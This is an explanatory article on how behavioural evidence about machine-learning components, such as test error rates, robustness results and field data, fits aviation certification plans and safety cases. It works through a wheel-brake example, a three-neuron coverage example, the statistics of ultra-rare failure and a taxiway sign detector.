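# Linking evidence about machine-learning behaviour to safety cases and certification plans

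## What certification plans and safety cases require

Certification is the process by which a public authority approves a product, such as an airliner, before it may enter service. The company seeking approval (the applicant) must show, largely through documents, that the product meets the safety requirements in law. Because no authority has the staff to test every part of an aircraft itself, it agrees on a certification plan with the applicant in advance and examines the records afterwards. The plan sets out which requirements apply, how the applicant will show compliance and what evidence it will deliver. Other industries, including railways and nuclear power, rely more on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

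Engineers now want to put machine learning (ML) into systems that need this kind of approval. An ML component is a part of a system that consists of one or more trained models and the pre- and post-processing they need. Most of what is known about such a component comes from behavioural evidence, which is observations of the trained model's outputs on test inputs, in simulation or in use. Developers and regulators have tried to connect that evidence to certification plans and safety cases for aircraft, cars, medical devices and general-purpose AI models. Both kinds of document developed around conventional engineering, so a conventional example comes first.

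### Who approves an aircraft system

In civil aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issue type certificates, which approve a design rather than a single aircraft. Under the FAA order that governs this work, *Type Certification* (2023), the agency first sets the certification basis, which lists the exact rules, and the edition of each, that the design must meet. The applicant must agree to this basis.

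Under the order, if a design has a novel or unusual feature that the existing rules do not adequately cover, the FAA writes special conditions, which are extra rules for that project. For example, builders of small aeroplanes began to use composites for primary structure in the 1980s, and the FAA covered these designs through special conditions until it revised the rules in 1993. Issue papers record significant open questions, their status and how the parties settled them.

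Many rules state a required result but leave the method open. A means of compliance is a method the authority accepts for showing that a design meets the requirement. The FAA publishes such methods in advisory circulars, and an applicant may propose a different one. EASA does the same in Europe. Under its *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), an alternative method for software must meet the relevant requirements, ensure an equivalent level of software safety and get EASA's approval.

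### From a hazard to a probability and a grade

The wheel brakes of an airliner are a convenient example because a public illustration of their whole development process already exists. *AIR6110 Contiguous Aircraft/System Development Process Example*, published by SAE International, an engineering society that issues aerospace standards, follows the brakes from the aircraft as a whole down to the Brake System Control Unit. *Contract-based design and safety analysis of an aircraft wheel brake system* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2015) later presented formal models of the same system, with its normal, alternate and emergency modes. The example here is the software in the control unit that turns the position of the brake pedals into a braking command. Its figures are round numbers for illustration, not SAE's.

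Safety work starts with a functional hazard assessment. Safety engineers list each function of the aircraft and ask what would happen in each phase of flight if it stopped working or worked wrongly. Their answers are called failure conditions, such as losing all wheel braking on landing or the brakes locking during take-off. A failure condition is a state that affects the aircraft or the people in or near it, and to which one or more failures or errors contribute.

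The engineers then grade each failure condition by its worst credible effect. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the advisory circular on system safety for large aeroplanes, defines five severity classes. The last column of the table adds the development assurance level (DAL) that normally goes with each class.

| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed likelihood | Average probability per flight hour | DAL |
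|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | None | E |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | On the order of $10^{-3}$ or less | D |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | Remote | On the order of $10^{-5}$ or less | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | On the order of $10^{-7}$ or less | B |
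| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | On the order of $10^{-9}$ or less | A |

The probability is the quantitative safety objective for the failure condition. Engineers compute it by dividing the number of times they predict the condition will occur, over the whole life of every aircraft of the type, by the total hours those aircraft will fly. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, the total is $6 \times 10^{7}$ hours. At $10^{-7}$ per hour, about six hazardous events of a given kind would be expected in the fleet's lifetime. At $10^{-9}$, the expected number is 0.06, so most likely the event never happens. Because the objectives are worded as "on the order of" a number, the FAA may accept a calculated result up to three times that number for the two strictest objectives.

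Suppose the assessment classes loss of all braking as hazardous, with an objective of $10^{-7}$ per flight hour. The engineers must then show that the proposed design can meet it, usually with a fault tree, a diagram that works down from the failure condition to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. If the brakes have two independent channels and each fails once in 10,000 flights, both fail on the same flight once in 100 million flights. With an average flight of five hours, that is $2 \times 10^{-9}$ per flight hour, well within the objective.

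The multiplication is valid only if the two channels fail independently. If both run the same software, a mistake in it can make both fail at the same moment, and the calculation is invalid. The engineers also cannot simply assign the software its own failure rate and include that in the tree. Pai (2025) notes in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that the prevailing guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software, and that in conventional systems only hardware items receive a share of the quantitative objective.

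Software gets a DAL instead. Development assurance, as the FAA defines it, covers all the planned and systematic actions that show, to an adequate level of confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. The reasoning is practical. Engineers can test a simple device exhaustively, but they cannot put a complex system into every state it might reach, so they control how people build it. The worse the effect of a failure, the more rigorous the development has to be. The control unit's software in this example comes out at level B. (When the grade belongs to a single hardware or software item, its name is item development assurance level, or IDAL. Independence in the design can sometimes justify a lower grade for an item than for the function it serves.)

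The FAA began to attach probabilities to system failures in 1982, as aircraft took on more functions whose failure could destroy them. It intended these probabilities to supplement engineering judgement. Meeting a probability target is some evidence of compliance, but it may not be enough. A separate rule requires that no single failure cause a catastrophic condition.

Four industry standards cover this work. ARP4754B governs the development of the aircraft and its systems, including how developers set requirements, pass them down to smaller parts and assign DALs. ARP4761A governs the safety assessment and explains methods such as the hazard assessment and the fault tree. DO-178C applies once a piece of software has requirements and a DAL, and DO-254 applies to electronic hardware in the same way.

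### Plans, records and audits

Once the requirements and grades are set, the applicant writes the certification plan for the braking system. The plan lists the rules that apply, gives a means of compliance for each, and commits the applicant to particular analyses, tests and reports. The FAA advises applicants to secure early agreement on the means of compliance, because a disagreement found after two years of development is expensive. In some projects, the applicant and the FAA merge the applicant's plan with the FAA's internal one into a project specific certification plan, which both sign. This plan can include milestones and performance measures, but the FAA order does not allow it to guarantee a certificate by a fixed date.

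Software has its own plan below this one, the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification (PSAC). *DO-178C* (2022), by the consultancy and tool vendor Rapita Systems, summarises the PSAC's contents as the software the developer intends to build, the hardware it will run on and the design assurance processes the developer will use. For the brake software, the PSAC would give the level as B and the means of compliance as DO-178C.

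The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes three layers of guidance: objectives, activities that satisfy the objectives, and descriptions of the evidence that shows the developer has satisfied them. DO-178C has 71 objectives at level A, 69 at level B, 62 at level C and 26 at level D, and an applicant who chooses the standard has to meet every objective for the software's level. Supplements add or change objectives for particular techniques, such as formal methods, and the applicant has to explain in the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification (PSAC) which objectives apply to which parts of the software.

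The evidence for the brake software is mostly a chain of documents. A system requirement ("full pedal travel shall command maximum braking") leads to software requirements, then to a design, then to source code, and finally to the executable program in the unit. The chain also includes test cases derived from the requirements, their results, and structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests exercised. Reviewers should be able to start at any link and trace the chain in both directions.

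Under the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), a review may combine reading documents, interviewing staff, watching activities and sampling data, with sampling as the primary method. An FAA engineer might choose a few requirements, trace each one to its test results, and judge the whole from that sample. The engineer can do the review at their desk or at the developer's site, and the FAA can delegate it to a designee, a person authorised to act on its behalf. The FAA's level of involvement depends on factors including the software level, the novelty of the technology and the applicant's track record.

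The industry customarily divides these audits into four stages of involvement: planning, development, verification and a final review. The number is not fixed, and a revision of the same order, the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017), cut part of the chapter on reviews to allow more flexibility. Before tests that count towards certification, an inspector also checks that the unit contains the correct version of the software and that it was loaded by the approved procedure. At the end, the developer submits a Software Accomplishment Summary, which compares the developer's work with the commitments in the PSAC and lists unresolved problems.

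The regulator receives only some of the safety documents. In the wheel brake example, according to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, the company submits the hazard assessment of the braking system and keeps other safety documents in-house, but should be able to produce them on request.

### Safety cases

A safety case makes its reasoning explicit. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into the usual elements of claims, evidence and argument. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the brakes are acceptably safe for landing". Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test report. The argument is the rule that links the evidence to the claim, usually by splitting a large claim into smaller ones until each is small enough for a piece of evidence to support.

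Many safety cases use Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram language that came out of the University of York in the 1990s. (York's later method for ML components, AMLAS, uses it too.) Claims appear as "goals" in rectangles, the way of splitting them as "strategies" in parallelograms, evidence as "solutions" in circles, and the conditions under which a goal holds as "context" in rounded boxes. Arrows join them. Written as an outline instead of a diagram, a small case for the brakes might run:

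- Goal 1: The braking system is acceptably safe for landing.
  - Context: Runways and weather within the limits of the flight manual.
  - Strategy: Argue over every failure condition in the hazard assessment, and over the assessment's completeness.
    - Goal 2: Loss of all braking is no more frequent than $10^{-7}$ per flight hour.
      - Solution: Fault tree, with failure data for each hardware part.
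    - Goal 3: Developers have found and corrected software errors with the rigour of level B.
      - Solution: Software Accomplishment Summary and test results.
    - Goal 4: The hazard assessment includes every failure condition that matters.
      - Solution: Report of an independent review.

A real case would have many more branches. Even in this one, a reviewer could accept the fault tree and the test results but still reject Goal 1, because the case has no branch for the maintenance errors that could disable both channels. The reviewer would then be objecting to the strategy, and could use the diagram to show where the objection applies.

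Civil airworthiness certification relies on plans and standards, while safety cases are the norm in much of air traffic management, in defence (UK Defence Standard 00-56 requires one), in railway signalling under the European standard EN 50129, and in nuclear power. UL 4600, a US standard for self-driving vehicles, is also built around a safety case. The division is not sharp. Lee and colleagues list aerospace with rail and nuclear power as a traditional user of safety cases, which is fair for military aircraft but less so for airliner software.

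The bigger difference is who has to justify confidence in the software. The committee behind DO-178C has already decided that meeting the standard's objectives gives enough confidence, and an applicant can rely on that decision without defending it. The author of a safety case has to make a new argument, and the regulator has to be able to judge it.

### How a supervised model comes about

Most proposals for ML in aircraft concern supervised learning, in which an algorithm builds a model from examples labelled with the right answer. Such a model might, for example, report whether a runway in a camera image is clear or occupied. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report that aims to inform the FAA, describes the stages of supervised learning.

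The developers first specify the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the component is meant to work. For the runway model it might list the kinds of runway, the range of distances, the hours of daylight and the minimum visibility. They collect images across those conditions, sometimes adding synthetic ones from a simulator, and people label each image with the correct answer. They then divide the images into a training set, a validation set and a test set. ("Validation" is an unlucky word here. In aircraft engineering it means checking that the requirements are the right ones; in ML the validation set is the data for tuning a model.)

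A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, its weights and biases. A loss function measures how far the network's answers are from the labels. During training, the algorithm repeatedly runs training images through the network, computes the loss, and changes the weights slightly to lower it. Between rounds, the developers use the validation set to compare versions and to adjust settings that the algorithm does not learn, such as the number of layers. When they are satisfied, they measure the network's performance on the test set, which must be independent of the data used for training and tuning.

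Engineers then freeze the model so that it no longer learns. Pai points out that a frozen, or "static", model is deterministic in the sense that the same input always produces the same output, whether or not that output is correct. Engineers convert the frozen model into a program for the aircraft's computer, often trimming it in the process, and repeat the tests to confirm that the conversion has not changed its performance.

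What everyone would like to know is how often the frozen model will be wrong in use. In Pai's notation, $f$ is the model, $y$ the correct answer for an input $x$, and $\Pr_X(x)$ the probability of meeting that input in operation. The probability of failure is

$$\Pr(f(x) \neq y) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr\nolimits_X(x)$$

where $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ equals 1 if the model gets $x$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right. In words: add up the probabilities of all the inputs on which the model errs. This is one form of generalisation error, the expected error on inputs from the conditions of use. Nobody can compute the sum, because nobody has every input or its exact probability, so developers estimate it from a sample.

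Test metrics estimate how often a model will be wrong in use. If a model that detects aircraft on a runway misjudges 40 of 10,000 test images, its measured error rate is 0.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.12 percentage points, provided the test images are independent draws from the conditions of use. Developers usually report more than one metric, since a missed aircraft and a false alarm have different consequences.

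Robustness tests check whether a model's answers stay correct when its inputs change slightly. Testers might darken images, blur them or add noise, all within stated bounds. Agogino and colleagues also want to know how a model responds to out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in its training data, such as snowy images for a model trained on summer ones.

Formal proofs are more thorough than tests but narrower in scope. A mathematical tool can sometimes prove that no brightness change up to a given size will alter a model's answer for a particular image. The proof covers every change within that bound, including those nobody tested, but it holds only for that image, bound and property.

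Data records document where the examples came from, how well they cover the ODD, who checked the labels, and whether the test set was kept separate from the training data. EASA makes such records part of what it calls learning assurance. They matter because the data specify much of the behaviour that written requirements would specify in ordinary software. If the data include no images of a runway at dusk, nothing else specifies what the model should do in those conditions.

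Field data come from operation, or from running the component alongside the existing system while the crew ignores the component's output. They are the most direct check on whether the test set resembled real conditions. Agogino and colleagues suggest using them to reassess a model's performance after it enters service.

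## Why evidence of learned behaviour fits them poorly

Test scores, robustness results and field data all describe what a model did on particular inputs. The certification plan for the brake software, however, mainly requires records showing that people wrote down what the software should do and that every part of the program is there because of a written requirement. Engineers who try to use evidence of a model's behaviour in place of these records face problems with requirements, traceability, structural coverage, probability, representativeness and deployment.

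### Requirements and traceability

A brake engineer can write "full pedal travel shall command maximum braking", and a tester can derive tests from that sentence alone. Engineers can write "report any aircraft on the runway" for the runway camera model, but nobody can specify in pixels what an aircraft looks like, so the labelled images supply that part of the definition.

The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), an industry research body at Texas A&M, examined the problem with staff from Airbus, Boeing, NASA, the FAA and others. Its *Final Report AFE 87* (2020) concluded that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification, because it may be incomplete and is not guaranteed to represent the possible inputs. Reviewers can check a written specification for gaps, and may notice, for example, that the brake requirements don't cover a failed pedal sensor. They are much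 less likely to notice what is missing from a set of 100,000 runway images. Human review is also less reliable here because, as AVSI notes, changes to an image too small for people to see can change a network's answer.

Simple inputs narrow this gap but don't close it. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes ADIMA, a system that identifies which kind of LED is wired to an aircraft computer by comparing its voltage and current with laboratory measurements. The LEDs are easy to describe, but the set of other devices is open-ended. The safety assessment rates mistaking one of those devices for an LED as potentially catastrophic because it could start a fire. ADIMA has a second network to flag unfamiliar devices, but data also define that network's behaviour.

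Learned behaviour also undermines traceability. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) explains that tracing code back to requirements has to justify every line, which exposes unintended functions. If a developer leaves an old test mode in the brake software, a reviewer will find lines with no requirement behind them and ask why they are there.

A neural network consists of a few generic lines of code that multiply and add, plus anywhere from a handful to many millions of weights. The code traces to the requirement to run the network, but the weights don't trace to any particular requirement, because training adjusts them all together to lower the loss over all the examples, and a single weight contributes to many different answers. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a presentation from the avionics company Collins Aerospace, calls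 the traceability objectives irrelevant for this reason. Developers can still trace a model to its dataset and training run, which helps them find the cause of an error but doesn't show that the network does nothing beyond its requirements.

### Structural coverage on three neurons

Structural coverage is DO-178C's other check for unintended functions. If the requirements-based tests never reach some of the code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

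A very small network is enough to show why this check fails. Suppose the network has to warn the crew when the aircraft is more than 10 metres from the runway centreline. Its input $x$ is the deviation in metres, positive to the right and negative to the left. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, usually followed by a simple function such as $\max(0,\cdot)$, which turns negative results into zero. This network has two hidden neurons and one output neuron:

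$$h_1 = \max(0, x) \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x) \qquad y = h_1 + w\,h_2 - 10$$

The system warns when $y$ is positive. The network is correct when $w = 1$. Suppose the training data contained few deviations to the left, and training ended with $w = 0.2$. The network would then warn of deviations to the left only beyond 50 metres.

A tester tries $x = 15$. The network computes $h_1 = 15$, $h_2 = 0$ and $y = 5$, and correctly warns. All three lines of the program ran, so statement coverage is 100%, but the test provides no information about deviations to the left.

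A stricter measure, branch coverage, can still miss errors. If the programmer writes each $\max$ as an if-statement, the tests $x = 15$, $x = -60$ and $x = 0$ together take every branch both ways, and the network gets all three right. But at $x = -20$ it gives $y = -6$ and wrongly stays silent.

In hand-written software, the same mistake would probably be a separate branch for the left side, with the limit 50 typed into it. The test at $x = 15$ would not execute that branch, the coverage tool would flag it, and a reviewer would see 50 where the requirement has 10. In the network, the number 50 does not appear anywhere, because it comes from dividing 10 by 0.2.

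The same is true of larger networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test case can give 100% coverage. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) goes through the DO-178C objectives for level C one by one and leaves statement coverage of the network out of scope because the figure would not be representative. Conventional methods could still be used to analyse how data and control pass between software components, so the coverage problem is confined to the learned part.

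### Error rates and the conditions behind them

The brake software has no failure rate in the fault tree. DO-178C gives no guidance on models that predict software reliability because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed" (quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*). The safety assessment relies on the software's development assurance level instead. By contrast, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends probabilistic testing of software, although it notes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

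ML developers supply error rates, a kind of number that DO-178C leaves out. The runway model in the earlier example misjudged 0.4% of its test images. At ten images a second, that would be 144 wrong answers an hour, while the objective for a hazardous failure condition is $10^{-7}$ per flight hour. The comparison is crude, since errors on successive images tend to cluster and a system can often tolerate one wrong answer. But the standards give no method for converting one figure into the other, so applicants have to derive a permitted error rate from the safety target themselves, as the developers of an airport sign detector did.

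The 0.4% also depends on which images the testers used. Suppose the model errs on 0.2% of daylight images and 4% of dusk images. Its overall error rate is 0.39% on a test set with 5% dusk images, but 1.72% at an airport where 40% of landings are at dusk.

Conventional software also meets different conditions at different airports, but its certification evidence does not depend on how often each condition occurs, because a test derived from a requirement passes or fails regardless. A learned model's test score is an average over a distribution, so the applicant has to show that the test distribution matches the one in operation, and the conventional plan has no place for that argument. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) had already warned, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, that reliability measured in testing predicts reliability in use only if the test cases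 are statistically representative of that use, and that nobody knew how to use a figure from one environment to predict reliability in another.

### The trained model and the embedded model

For conventional software, the final tests run on the program that will fly, but much of the evidence about a network comes from an earlier version running in a training framework on large computers. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) describes how the version on the aircraft can differ. The avionics computer may store numbers in 8 bits, which cover only the range −128 to 127. It may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. A compiler may keep an intermediate result at high precision in one place and round it in another.

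Valot and colleagues propose an error budget for this. Suppose a network has to estimate a distance to within 5 metres, and its worst error in testing was 4.2 metres. Any embedded version whose outputs stay within 0.8 metres of the original's still meets the limit, and engineers don't have to repeat the whole verification. Versions of several industrial models passed such checks, even at reduced numerical precision. The bounds come from a set of test inputs, so other inputs could produce a larger difference unless engineers reproduce the arithmetic exactly. Still, this is the easiest of the six mismatches to deal with, because both versions exist and anyone can compare them.

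### The arithmetic of rare failure

If the process evidence is weak, an obvious response is to test for longer. How long can be worked out in a few lines.

Suppose a component fails with probability $p$ in any hour, independently of other hours. The chance of $n$ hours without a failure is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no worse than $p$, testers need a record so long that a component with rate $p$ would have had only a 5% chance of producing it:

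$$e^{-pn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

| Claimed failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one unit running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 3,000 | 4 months |
| $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| $10^{-7}$ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| $10^{-9}$ | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

Evidence for a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour would require fifty fleets of 1,000 aircraft to fly their entire service lives without a failure, but the applicant needs that evidence before the first aircraft enters service.

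Two papers published in 1993 made this argument about ordinary software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system allowed to fail with probability $10^{-9}$ in a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is $10^{10}$ hours, so testers would wait about 1.1 million years on average for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. If the system handles ten inputs a second, the permitted failure probability per input is about $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$.

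Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result with a Bayesian argument. An observer who starts out knowing nothing about a system and sees it run for $t_0$ hours without failure should give it a probability of $t_0/(t_0+t)$ of surviving another $t$ hours. This probability is one half when $t = t_0$, so the observer would need to see $10^9$ hours without failure to give the system even odds of surviving another $10^9$ hours.

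Fixing faults as they appear, which for ML means retraining on each new failure, does not solve this problem. Frequent faults show up early and rare ones remain, so each further gain takes longer. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the failure data of one experimental program and estimated that it would meet the target only after 23 faults were removed, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

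Combining two mediocre components doesn't help much either, because, as with the two brake channels, the calculation is valid only if they fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, a separately developed version is more likely to fail on it too. Fog, for example, makes the task harder for two networks that both read camera images.

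The one exception is a system that receives inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the same target takes 1.3 years of testing. Networks can often process recorded or simulated data far faster than real time, so this looks promising, but somebody also has to know the right answer to every test. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They thought the doubt had then moved to the test equipment and to the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each output is correct. They also objected to readers who had taken a fixed numerical limit from their earlier paper, since what testers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing they can pay for.

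Nobody can demonstrate $10^{-9}$ for ordinary software, so authorities rely on the development process when they approve it. Littlewood and Strigini disliked this approach and complained in 2011 that others were citing their argument to defend it. AVSI considers it arguably justified for conventional software, because the established techniques have proved very effective at limiting design errors, but found no techniques that give equivalent confidence for ML. An applicant with a learned component therefore loses much of the process argument and cannot use the statistical argument at these rates either.

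### What prior knowledge can add

The $3/p$ rule takes no account of what engineers know before testing starts. A Bayesian assessor can use that knowledge by stating a prior belief about the failure rate and updating it with the test results. When the data contain few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and a prior chosen for mathematical convenience can make it more optimistic than the assessor intended. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a small part of a prior, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is below $\epsilon$". The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least favourable conclusion.

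Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to self-driving cars. They asked how many miles without a fatality would give 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe as human drivers, who have about $1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ fatalities per mile. A well-known RAND Corporation study had answered 275 million, which is the $3/p$ rule. In the conservative method, the assessor has confidence $\theta$ that the developers achieved a goal $\epsilon$. The worst prior puts probability $\theta$ exactly at $\epsilon$ and the rest just above the limit $p$. After $n$ clean miles, the confidence that the rate is within the limit is

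$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

and setting this to 95% gives

$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{19(1-\theta)}{\theta}$$

With a goal 100 times safer than human drivers and a prior confidence of 90%, the required distance falls to 69 million miles. With a prior confidence of 10%, it rises to 476 million. At 95% it is zero, which shows how much the conclusion depends on the prior. No number of clean miles will support a claim better than $\epsilon$.

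For an aircraft function with a limit of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour, a goal 100 times better than that limit and 90% prior confidence that the goal is met, the same formula gives about 750 million failure-free hours. That is a quarter of what the simple rule requires, but still too many to collect in practice. The 90% confidence also needs evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest a separate safety subsystem, simple enough to build without ML and verify by conventional methods. The reply to the 1993 papers therefore works best when safety does not depend on the learned component.

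Learned components also fail during testing, and each failure increases the amount of testing needed to support a reliability claim. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) notes that nobody can expect ML-based driving software to be free of faults. In one comparison, Zhao and colleagues calculated the miles needed to support a claim that the fatality rate was 20% lower than that of human drivers, given 43 recorded fatalities. The classical method needed about 5 billion miles and the conservative one 79 billion.

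The same mathematics gives the extra testing needed when earlier evidence may not be representative. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a fatality, and the company wants to make the same claim in another. An assessor who is 99% confident that the fatality rate will be no higher in the new city needs another 19 million fatality-free miles there. At 80% confidence, the assessor needs about 170 million. Additional evidence from the old setting can also stop raising confidence. In a numerical example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a vehicle has completed 200 scenarios without failure in its new setting. Adding 1,000 from the old setting raises confidence only from 0.844 to about 0.899, where it levels off.

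The quality of the records matters too. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines classifiers such as a monitor that decides whether a car should brake. If the log only counts failures, without separating missed dangers from false alarms, even an analysis meant to be conservative can produce dangerously optimistic claims. Recording the difference takes work, because when the monitor makes the car brake and nothing bad happens, an analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise to judge whether the decision was right. The analysis also assumes that successive decisions are independent, as does the $3/p$ rule, but Salako and Muhammad concede that this is at best approximately true.

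### What the industry's own reviews concluded

AVSI's project concluded that the current guidance is "necessary but insufficient" for ML. Any hardware or software that runs a model should still meet the intent of the existing standards, but something has to be added to cover the learned behaviour. The project expected the first applications to use networks that stop learning before certification, and recommended recertifying any later update before it goes into service.

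The project also looked at runtime monitors, which would check a network and switch to a conventional backup when the network approaches an unsafe state. It judged that monitors could keep the system adequately safe if they detect and intercept bad behaviour quickly enough. This works well when a conventional system can do the same job, though less efficiently. It is much harder when no conventional system can do the network's job, and such jobs are a large part of the reason for wanting ML.

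Switching from a certification plan to a safety case would remove some of the difficulty, because a safety case doesn't have to contain a coverage figure or a line-by-line trace. But its author has to argue from scratch that the software deserves confidence, and AVSI considered this an open problem because industry had no accepted and credible way to do it.

In 2021, SAE International and EUROCAE, the European organisation that writes standards for aviation equipment, published a joint statement of concerns as AIR6988 and ER-022. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed the software, hardware and system standards for compatibility with typical ML development. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021) describes this review as a gap analysis of why those standards "cannot be reliably used".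 Warwick's *Aviation Week* article, *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, reported the conclusion that existing standards are not adequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems and that the industry would have to develop new means of compliance. The two bodies then began writing a new standard.

### A frozen network as ordinary software

Some engineers think ML is less unusual than this account suggests. A frozen network is a fixed, deterministic program with a part number, and an inspector can check that the right version is on the aircraft. These engineers think existing processes can handle most of it, and the FAA's roadmap is close to this view. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, applicants should use existing processes except where these are clearly inadequate.

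The view is right about determinism. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) argues that aviation's requirements break down for AI systems because these systems are non-deterministic, and cites models that pick their outputs partly at random. Many chatbots do this, but a frozen image classifier doesn't, and the six mismatches would remain even if every network always gave the same output for the same input.

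The view is most useful for deployment. Once the weights are fixed, turning them into an executable program is ordinary software work, and AVSI leaves that step to DO-178C and DO-254.

The mismatches over traceability and coverage disappear for software at level D. Cofer explains that the standard treats software at this level largely as a black box, so the developer shows by testing that it meets its requirements and has to show very little about how it works inside. The FAA has accepted a means of compliance for a level D network that advises on cruise altitude. Developers seeking approval at a higher level still have to resolve both mismatches.

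Cofer suggests that networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs could qualify up to level A if developers rule out unintended behaviour by mathematical proof or extremely dense testing. For example, testing the three-neuron network at every metre from −100 to 100 would expose the silent zone. Larger networks are harder to check in these ways. One of the early proof tools that AVSI reviewed could handle a collision-avoidance network with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons, whereas even a simple network for reading handwritten digits may have 630,016. Later tools were far faster, but as of 2020 nobody had shown that they worked on real systems.

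How engineers can specify a network's requirements depends on its job. If the network replaces an existing algorithm to save memory or computing time, the old algorithm can serve as the specification, and engineers can compare the two. A network that recognises aircraft in camera images has no earlier algorithm to use in this way.

Freezing the network does very little to solve the problems of probability and representativeness. Butler and Finelli pointed out in 1993 that a program is either correct or incorrect, but its errors arrive unpredictably because its inputs do. A frozen network will make the same mistake on the same image every time, and nobody knows when that image will appear. The brake software and the runway model also differ in what counts as finished. If the brake software gave 40 wrong answers in 10,000 tests, its developer would have to correct the fault or justify leaving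 it in. The developer of the runway model can retrain it, and will probably end up with a different set of errors.

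## Deriving a permitted error rate for an airport sign detector

The standards lack a method for turning a safety target per flight hour into an error rate per image, and in 2025 Pai, who works for the contractor KBR at NASA's Ames Research Center, proposed one. EASA's guidance proposes that applicants relate the two numbers, but Pai found nothing in it on how to derive one from the other.

The example is an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft. A forward-facing camera films the taxiway, and a neural network checks each image for the "No Entry" signs that mark restricted areas. Post-processing combines the network's outputs over several images to determine whether a sign is there. If so, a controller alerts the crew and can also apply the brakes. Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues assessed this system in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*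 (2024). Pai reuses their figures, corrects parts of their analysis and considers only the alert.

### From the failure condition to a window of 12 images

The pilot is supposed to see the sign and slow down anyway, so the alert matters mainly when the pilot is distracted. Dmitriev and colleagues therefore class its loss or malfunction as minor, which allows about one failure in 1,000 flight hours. *Runway Sign Classifier*, which covers a closely related system, says that a variant feeding sign data to autonomous aircraft control could need a much stricter assurance level, B or even A.

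Pai's fault tree starts from a malfunction of the alert, which can be a false alert or a missing one. The earlier analysis treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function. Pai separates the two, because an alert can fail to appear while all the equipment is working. The malfunction's possible causes appear below it in the tree and include a fault in the flight warning system, other hardware failures and the ML component's failure to confirm a sign. As usual, the tree excludes errors in conventional software.

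The ML component, by contrast, gets a failure probability, which breaks with convention. In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Pai (2023) asked whether a model can have a failure rate at all. The people writing the new aviation standard were divided on this, and Pai thought EASA contradicted itself by accepting failure rates for models but not for software. Pai's 2025 answer is that a model can have a failure rate, because the images that a frozen network gets wrong turn up with some frequency.

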